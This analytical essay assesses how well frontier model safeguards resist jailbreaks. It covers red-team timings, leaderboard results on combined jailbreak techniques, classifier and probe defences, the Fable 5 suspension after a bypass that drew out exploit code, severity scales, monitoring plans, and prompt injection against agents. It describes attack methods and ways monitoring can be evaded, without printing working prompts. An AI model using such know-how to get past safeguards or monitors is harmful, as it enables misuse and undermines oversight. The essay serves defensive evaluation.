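Known attacks have nearly stopped working on the best-defended models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, static templates almost never succeeded in about 47,000 attempts against each of two Claude models. Repeating a plain request also seems to work much less often than it once did. Timm and colleagues put 360 harmful requests about weapons and hacking to four leading models, ten times each and without any jailbreak. By their automated count, Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to the older Llama 2-7B, half eventually succeeded, although that study used different requests and ten times as many tries.

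Not every company has kept up. Some of the jailbreaks that still work on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use techniques from public forums and code repositories. A person could find these in about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results that Timm and colleagues report in full. A known attack can also start working again. One-shot persuasion, a published method, hardly ever worked on Fable 5 but succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1, though a better attacker model may explain part of the rise.

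### How long an expert needs

A low success rate for static attacks could just mean that developers have blocked the attacks already in circulation. Testing whether safeguards have improved beyond that requires looking for new attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by acting as an attacker and trying to get past companies' safeguards.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Defenders had still greatly increased the effort a jailbreak takes, though measuring only whether an expert eventually succeeds would show no progress. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to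 break the older system and more than 7 hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long.

The two times in this comparison measure different tasks. The red team spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the 7 hours inventing a new one. If the older system's developer had patched the public attack and changed nothing else, the red team might have needed hours there too. So an unknown part of the 40-fold rise comes from the disappearance of a known attack, and the rest from resistance to unfamiliar ones. Even without the ratio, the 7 hours are informative, because a specialist in breaking these systems needed most of a working day to find a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

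The figures also come from only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields. Davies, who leads the red team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The red team's own improvement makes the defenders' progress look smaller than it was. Davies reports that his team has answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a red team with fixed skills would probably have found the newer system even harder to break.

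More recent results don't show the time continuing to rise. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. These tests concerned hacking, so they can't be compared directly with the biology figures, but they suggest that a new attack on a well-defended product still typically takes several hours of expert work.

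### New combinations of familiar techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests combinations of known jailbreak techniques, which fall between old prompts and newly invented attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 static techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and rewrote each to work with any request. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a role-play or a document to complete. Another 21 strengthen a strategy, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built 500 more from techniques that usually work.

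Each combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. Those that did were tried on 24 new requests in that field and then on the full set of 72. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75 per cent of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
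|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate leaderboard by the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it added in August. The costs are what the team spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so they depend partly on each company's prices.

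These results are better evidence of general resistance than a rerun of old prompts would be, because a rerun mostly measures how thoroughly companies have patched those prompts. A new combination uses the same underlying mechanisms with different wording, so a defence that recognised only the old wording would fail against it. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or their filters, must have learned something more general than a list of prompts.

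The test is still easier than an adaptive search, because the attack uses only known techniques and doesn't respond to the target. A developer can prepare by training against each technique and a good sample of combinations, but can't train against a technique that doesn't yet exist. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five fields, the success rates of expert-built and random combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and note that these can work particularly well against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

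Finding nothing in 1,000 random draws also leaves a lot of room for undiscovered jailbreaks. If a share q of all combinations worked, the chance of drawing none of them would be

(1 − q)^1,000,

which is above 5 per cent as long as q is below about 0.3 per cent. If the sample was representative, a share that small would still amount to as many as 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,000, if one exists, but that figure uses the same kind of reasoning. It applies to an attacker who keeps drawing blindly from this collection, and an attacker who learns from the replies might pay much less.

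The automated judges were also conservative, missing 23.6 per cent of the answers that people considered successful jailbreaks. If they missed successes evenly, a combination that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and not count as universal. These misses probably matter little for the strongest models. For each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the team read 100 responses to jailbreak attempts and in the final count found no successful jailbreaks.

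Results for GPT-5.6 show how much a static test can miss. According to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, so FAR.AI later tested a somewhat better-defended product. But AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar attacks, even though OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks for more than 700,000 hours of processor time. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

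The improvement therefore extends only partly to unfamiliar attacks. The best systems resist new combinations of old techniques, but an expert who keeps trying still gets through, although it now takes hours instead of minutes.

### Protection follows investment

The improvement is also uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Across companies, the time needed to break the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

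A new version of a model can improve in only one field. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology among the expert-built combinations for Grok 4.3, and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that models have developed a general unwillingness to help people do serious harm, because a model with that unwillingness should not refuse to help with pathogens and then give way on chemical weapons. Models also don't seem to become robust just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' resistance in a public attack competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and found that the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI adds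 that greater capability can even help an attacker, for example if the model can decode text that a weaker monitoring program can't.

Davies, AISI and FAR.AI all say the unevenness reflects where companies have spent effort. Companies have concentrated on biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic and where, AISI suggests, there may be fewer legitimate requests to block by accident. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began to deploy in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. FAR.AI is optimistic in its announcement, reporting that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and that other companies already use defences that would close it.

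This is a good answer to worries about misuse. The poorly defended fields are mostly ones that companies have neglected, and the well-defended ones show that companies can fix this. It is a weaker answer to the shallow-patch reading. If a company has to repeat the work for every field, its safeguards have come to cover more cases, which is exactly what safety training does on that reading. Much depends on whether companies have spent the money on changing how the models behave or on the filters around them.

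### How a filter can read the model's activity

Much of the work on stopping jailbreaks has gone into filters. When Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model without them and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The model's safety training had thus stopped only about one attack in seven, and the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of the rest. However, the classifiers also required 23.7 per cent more computation and made the product refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

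Attackers also found ways past the original system. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer. The system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss a meaning that was clear only from the two together. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that checks each answer alongside the request. This cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50 per cent more computing.

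The company then found a much cheaper way to do most of the screening, which reuses the model's activations. A detector called a linear probe takes the list of these numbers at a given step, h, and computes a weighted sum,

s = w · h + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. If s is above a threshold, the probe flags the exchange. The model has to compute h anyway, so the extra cost is tiny.

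When the probe flags an exchange, the system only passes it to the stronger classifier and combines the two results, so Anthropic can let the probe flag too readily without annoying many users. The finished system adds about 1 per cent to the compute needed, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Their search was far longer than the 7 hours in AISI's comparison, though the attackers' skill may have differed too.

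Because the probe uses the model's own activations, it is harder to divide credit between the model and the filter. The probe can work only if the model has already learned to represent harmful and harmless exchanges differently. Anthropic argues that using activations makes the probe harder to evade, since an attacker can change what a model writes more easily than how it represents the subject. But a model could learn such representations in pretraining, because it has to distinguish text about poisons from text about cooking to predict either well. And when the probe blocks an answer that the model would otherwise have given, the model's representation of the danger was not enough to make it refuse.

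A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it. Timm and colleagues asked Grok 4.5 whether each of their 360 requests was harmful, and in all but one case it either said yes or declined to rate the request. Yet hundreds of jailbreaks succeeded against the same model. Fable 5 had a perfect score on this question, but that is little evidence that the model itself recognised the harm, because the team counted blocked requests as recognised and a filter could have produced the whole result.

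### Model or filter

Fable 5 shows how large the filter's share can be. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for trusted partners, and differs only in its filter. In a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off gained full control of the program in more than half of the 41 test cases, so the underlying model is able and willing to do the work. On the same test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps.

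FAR.AI's data allow a similar comparison across companies. The table gives the rate at which each company's system blocked plain harmful requests before the model generated anything, averaged over Timm and colleagues' two sets of requests. It also gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. These costs differ from the earlier averages because they come from a second method, which accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

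| Field | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% blocked; none found | 90%; none found | 99%; none found | 82%; none found |
| Chemical | 100%; none found | 1%; none found | 1%; $307 | 39%; $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%; none found | 11%; none found | 0%; $393 | 6%; $136 |
| Explosive | 100%; none found | 8%; none found | 0%; $316 | 0%; $164 |
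| Cyber | 100%; none found | 88%; none found | 0%; $581 | 0%; $206 |

Gemini and Grok both use a filter that blocks most biology requests in advance, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either. In the other fields they block few requests or none, apart from Grok's 39 per cent in chemistry, and finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs a few hundred dollars at most. Grok's weaknesses in biology disappeared between versions 4.3 and 4.5, but the filter could explain this, so it is poor evidence that the model itself behaves better.

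The filter in Fable 5's system blocked every plain request, so we can learn almost nothing from the system's perfect record in this test about how the model would respond without the filter.

GPT-5.6 Sol provides the best evidence in this comparison for better behaviour. Its system blocked few requests about chemical, nuclear or explosive weapons, but none of the 1,500 combinations became a universal jailbreak in those fields. OpenAI describes its real-time misuse classifiers as covering cyber and biology, so the model's own training probably explains most of the resistance in the other fields. This is an inference, because the blocking rates are for plain requests and a filter might respond differently to disguised ones. In biology, training left gaps for the filters to cover. When testers used the model without the outer safeguards, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous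 information, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

### When the model does answer

Another way to separate the two is to look only at attempts that got a reply. Franco did this for tree search and one-shot persuasion, the two attacks run in full against all three Claude models.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew any reply, both attacks together | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
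| Tree search: success among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: success among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Tree search succeeded clearly less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8 over all attempts, at 5.0 and 8.5 per cent respectively, but the difference nearly disappears among answered attempts. The overall rate is the share of attempts answered multiplied by the success rate among them, so Franco's figures imply that Opus 4.8 answered about 84 per cent of tree-search attempts and Fable 5 about 52 per cent. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Opus 4.8 and its success rate among answered attempts had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been 8.2 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement came from Fable 5 not replying at all.

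Franco treats a missing reply as the model declining to engage, but a filter could equally be the cause. A model that refuses in its own words still returns text, so an empty reply looks more like a block from outside the model, though a technical fault could also produce one.

Comparing only the answered attempts can mislead, because the two models didn't answer the same ones. If a filter removed the prompts most likely to succeed, the 9.7 per cent understates how often attacks on Fable 5 would succeed without it, but if the filter mostly removed prompts the model would have refused anyway, the figure is an overstatement. Models with similar averages can also have different weaknesses. Over all attempts, tree search succeeded on 11.4 per cent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and only 0.6 per cent of those to Fable 5, but Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on requests for misinformation.

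The results for persuasion support the claim about behaviour much better. Fable 5 complied in 0.7 per cent of the attempts it answered, compared with 3.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. Missing replies could explain that difference only if the filter happened to remove just the persuasive prompts that would have worked. Otherwise, Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at refusing harmful requests made to look legitimate.

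That gain did not carry over to the next version, Fable 5.1. Persuasion worked in 9.5 per cent of the attempts that Fable 5.1 answered, almost 14 times the rate for Fable 5. Anthropic had loosened one restriction for Fable 5.1, allowing some searches for software flaws that it had blocked before, but this affected only cybersecurity, where persuasion still rarely worked. The change of attacker between the two rounds of tests may account for some of the increase. If it doesn't account for most of it, a single update undid the improvement that training had produced in Fable 5.

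## Whether the remaining weakness matters for misuse

On both readings, skilled attackers can still break the best-defended chatbots. On the progress reading, this matters little for misuse, and the argument has four premises. A jailbreak gives an attacker little that other tools don't already offer. Serious harm takes many successful steps, so a single harmful answer achieves little. Account checks and monitoring make it harder to keep trying. And developers soon fix the flaws that people find. A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 tested several of these premises.

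### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

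The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

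Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had not given access to any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It had told officials much the same before the order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

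Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

The evidence for this account is good but one-sided. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the outcome and chose the outside reviewer. The government has not published its own case, and CNAS, writing while the suspension was still in force, described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its testers pointed the weaker models to the code containing the flaw. If they did, the comparison would overstate those models' ability, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has identified the code that contains it.

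The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss than the rest of the report, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The safeguards therefore failed here at something they were meant to do. That failure may still have done the public no harm, if an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku 4.5.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard classifier.

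### What a jailbreak adds to other tools

The Amazon case supports the premise that a jailbreak adds little, but only for that jailbreak. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak that exposed its full abilities would give an attacker something no other public tool could. Anthropic accepts this, which is why it built the safeguards, and claims only that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

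A claim of this kind requires a way to rank jailbreaks, and the industry had none. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
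|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
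| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly or if one of its outputs is dangerous on its own, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while help with a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

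The Amazon technique was easy to use and discover, so it would have scored high on both criteria. But a technique that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, so this one would be too if weaker models really could do everything it got Fable 5 to do.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same behaviour was serious in 2021 and rates zero today. This implies that a jailbreak is most dangerous when a new model is ahead of all other tools, and becomes less so as they catch up. Developers therefore have a reason to defend a leading model most heavily in its first months. It also means a company can't permanently rate a jailbreak's severity from the model's answer alone.

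However, a scale that compares each jailbreak with whatever other tools are available at the time will miss harm that grows as the whole industry advances. Suppose three companies release equally capable models and attackers can jailbreak all of them. Each company can truthfully say that jailbreaking its model adds nothing to what attackers can do, because the other two models offer the same help. Yet attackers are much better off than they were before any of the models came out.

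CNAS proposes a rival scale, also with four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the content is, and how many people can get hold of the technique. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single reply from one that lasts through a conversation or a long agentic task. This seems a useful addition, since hacking a well-defended target takes a long series of actions. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single replies within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so AISI's was presumably narrower.

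Counts of jailbreaks are hard to interpret without a measure of severity. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This is another sign that static attacks are failing more often, although the suspension cut the testing short. The count doesn't show whether any of the 11 would have helped an attacker. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule out less severe ones.

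A jailbreak might also give an attacker little help if it made the model worse at the task. Elaborately disguising a request can confuse the model, so the attacker gets a harmful but poor answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this effect is much weaker in more capable models. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its score on biology questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when allowed to reason for as long as possible. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by 2 per cent.

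The finding comes from a single family of models answering harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. Performance fell more on tasks that require more reasoning, and a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 per cent in a preliminary test on agentic work. Some loss of ability may therefore still protect against the misuse of agents on long tasks. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release, and the trend supports their advice.

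### How many steps serious harm takes

A single useful answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt (2024) assumes that a small group of would-be bioterrorists using a model as an adviser would need at least hundreds of queries to get substantial help. Causing major harm through cybercrime would take many more. Tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Greenblatt suggests that limiting criminal queries to about 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million.

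The protection that comes from needing several steps depends on the kind of jailbreak. Suppose a project needs five harmful answers from a model, and each jailbreak attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. With one attempt per answer, an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1^5) of getting all five. With ten attempts per answer, the chance is about 12 per cent. With a universal jailbreak that works 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 59 per cent with one attempt per answer.

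A long chain of steps therefore defends well against narrow jailbreaks but poorly against universal ones. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system in its trends report, though as of 30 June 2026 Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

In biology, many of the steps take place in a laboratory, where a chatbot can only advise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much that advice helps. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safeguard classifiers, so the participants who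 used them were roughly like novices whose jailbreak had completely removed that layer of protection.

The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In a survey before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. Models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

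Some smaller differences favoured AI. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

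The trial is the best direct evidence that a jailbreak would have given a novice little practical help in mid-2025. It is less conclusive than the headline result suggests because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial with such low success rates would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

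The trial can't show how much later models would help. The newest models available, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and Fable 5 came out about ten months after it ended. Better models give wrong sequences and reagents less often. Novices may also have become better at using AI since the trial, when four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image. The participants were beginners, and a person with some training could spot errors and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

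One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post had proposed a very similar trial, in which biology undergraduates would work on laboratory projects for several weeks with or without AI. If the results are to decide how heavily to guard each new model, researchers would need to repeat such trials for each generation, which is hard to do in time when a trial takes eight weeks and the analysis takes months.

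Physical work doesn't provide this protection in cybersecurity, because a model working as an agent can carry out the steps itself. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 could often take over Chrome's JavaScript engine, and AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long hacking tasks. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 queries assumes that the model is not massively superhuman and mostly saves labour. The figure is less informative about a model that outperforms nearly all human experts, since a few successful runs against an important target might do great damage.

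### Accounts, monitoring and bans

If harm takes many queries, a developer has many chances to notice the misuse. Greenblatt's plan for a company that offers a powerful biology model online relies on this. The company would remove dangerous biology from its main model and offer a separate biology service, open only to users who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different monitoring programs would check every exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone caught seeking help with a bioweapon, or trying to jailbreak the service, would permanently lose access, and the company would report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

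The monitoring doesn't have to be very reliable, because the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to detection, with the chance of detection per query in place of the chance of success.

Greenblatt supposes that a plot needs 100 queries and that human experts can read 0.1 per cent of all traffic. If the process catches a harmful query only 5 per cent of the time, the company still has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching the plotter. The table extends the calculation to other values.

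| Harmful queries needed | 5% chance of detection per query | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The plan works well in the lower left of the table and badly in the upper right. More capable models could shift the risk towards the top, because users may need to ask them fewer questions to get the same help. Greenblatt acknowledges that between one and thirty queries might be enough if a model occasionally gave exceptionally good answers. He thinks this is unlikely to help much with bioterrorism, but sees it as a possible crux.

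The formula also assumes that detecting one query is independent of detecting the next, which is false for a good jailbreak. Suppose 5 per cent of attackers use a technique the monitors always notice, and the rest use one they never notice. The average chance of detection per query is still 5 per cent, but the company catches only 5 per cent of attackers, whether they send ten queries or a thousand. Uneven odds reduce the benefit of repeated jailbreak attempts in the same way, but here they hurt the defender.

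Greenblatt proposes making the monitors differ from one another. Some would see only the question, some only the reply, and others a paraphrase, so a single trick would be unlikely to fool all of them. He also expects bans to stop attackers from learning which tricks work, and adaptive attacks depend on that feedback. In the small experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers who couldn't see earlier replies never won.

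The monitoring has to be silent to deny attackers feedback, but when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This helps a programmer who triggered the filter by accident, but it also lets an attacker see exactly which prompts failed. According to CNAS, AISI's automated method for finding jailbreaks can refine its attacks using only a system's outward responses. Banning users after repeated blocks would limit this if attackers couldn't open another account.

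The Fable 5 suspension suggests that companies were still some way from Greenblatt's plan in June 2026. Anthropic had to shut out everyone, whereas a company that had checked every user's passport would have known which users were foreign. Anthropic did keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, though customers disliked the policy. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company reviewed recent use after Pliny the Liberator's claims and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The review is reassuring about clumsy attackers, but it could have missed those whose methods also fooled the monitoring.

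Large numbers of attackers pose another problem. Even with a 99.4 per cent chance of catching each plotter within a hundred queries, a company would be expected to miss a little over one in 200. Greenblatt proposes that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into bioweapon attempts should either close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. This would work if the first plotters were caught before any succeeded.

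One commenter on the post argued that states would start attacking AI systems once the systems surpassed human experts, because a state that wants only human expertise can hire it. These attackers would be more skilled and might need only a handful of answers. Greenblatt agreed, but suggested that AI might already have transformed the world by then. He made an exception for specialised systems that design drugs or viruses, and hoped that a person could check every request to them. A state could easily afford an attack, since FAR.AI's estimate for finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by random search starts at $14,000.

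Another commenter considered a biology student whose legitimate project looks suspicious. A student who risked losing access might pay for a competitor's less cautious service, so companies that monitor strictly could lose customers to those that don't. If so, a developer would need rules that bind its competitors too.

These measures don't work on open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it privately, where no company can monitor its use or close an account. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that users can remove the safety training and train the model further for harmful work. Greenblatt's plan excludes this case, and he hopes that developers will keep dangerous models closed. Capable open models make jailbreaks of closed ones less important, because attackers can use an open model instead, but they also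 make misuse in general harder to prevent.

### How soon developers fix a flaw

Within three weeks of the export controls, Anthropic had responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

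The 99 per cent figure measures performance against a known attack. Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report, then measured how often the classifier succeeded. This is the most favourable kind of static test. The company gives no corresponding figure for attackers who knew about the new classifier and revised the technique to avoid it. To judge how much the fix set attackers back, we would need to know how much longer the next bypass takes to find than this one did.

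Experience with other models suggests that someone may soon find another bypass. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported against GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. CNAS gives a general reason to expect this, which is that a system learns the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse from examples, and no finite set of examples determines where that line falls for every request.

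This flaw may also be hard to fix. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, and an attacker can use that same finding. Anthropic did block the technique, but with the drawback she predicted, since the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

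The fix may have done little to stop an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the earlier comparison was sound, the new classifier mainly changed which model answers the request. That would make it a reasonable way to settle a dispute with the government, but weak evidence that fixes make misuse harder.

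Companies also tend to revise broad fixes. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, so that biology questions sent users to a less capable model about 85 per cent less often. Many of the questions that had triggered the switch were about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. A company that blocks too much will come under pressure to block less, and each adjustment gives attackers a new boundary to explore.

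Finally, a developer can only fix the flaws it knows about. Amazon's researchers wrote a report, and Anthropic now invites outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, but a criminal with a working jailbreak has reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly. Greenblatt recommends an automated system that reads jailbreak forums, tests what people post there and retrains the classifiers. This should work well on public jailbreaks, which are the ones amateurs use. The developer has to rely on monitoring to notice private ones.

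### When the user is the victim

The four premises are meant for cases where the user wants to do harm. They fit much less well when the user is the victim, as in a prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in something an agent will read. An agent is a model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by reading email, browsing websites or making payments.

An attacker who hijacks an agent wants access to one person's messages, files or money rather than knowledge. No textbook or rival model can provide that access, so comparison with other tools is little help here. On the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, capability gain depends largely on whether the output would help an expert hacker. An agent that forwards a private document shows no hacking skill, but it may seriously harm the document's owner.

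A single step can also do harm, such as a payment to the wrong account or a leaked password. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, most of which tested prompt injection or the leaking of private data, attackers needed only one output that broke the rule, and they eventually succeeded more than a tenth of the time. An office worker would not accept a tool that gave away confidential information in a tenth of determined attempts, even if each leak was minor compared with bioterrorism.

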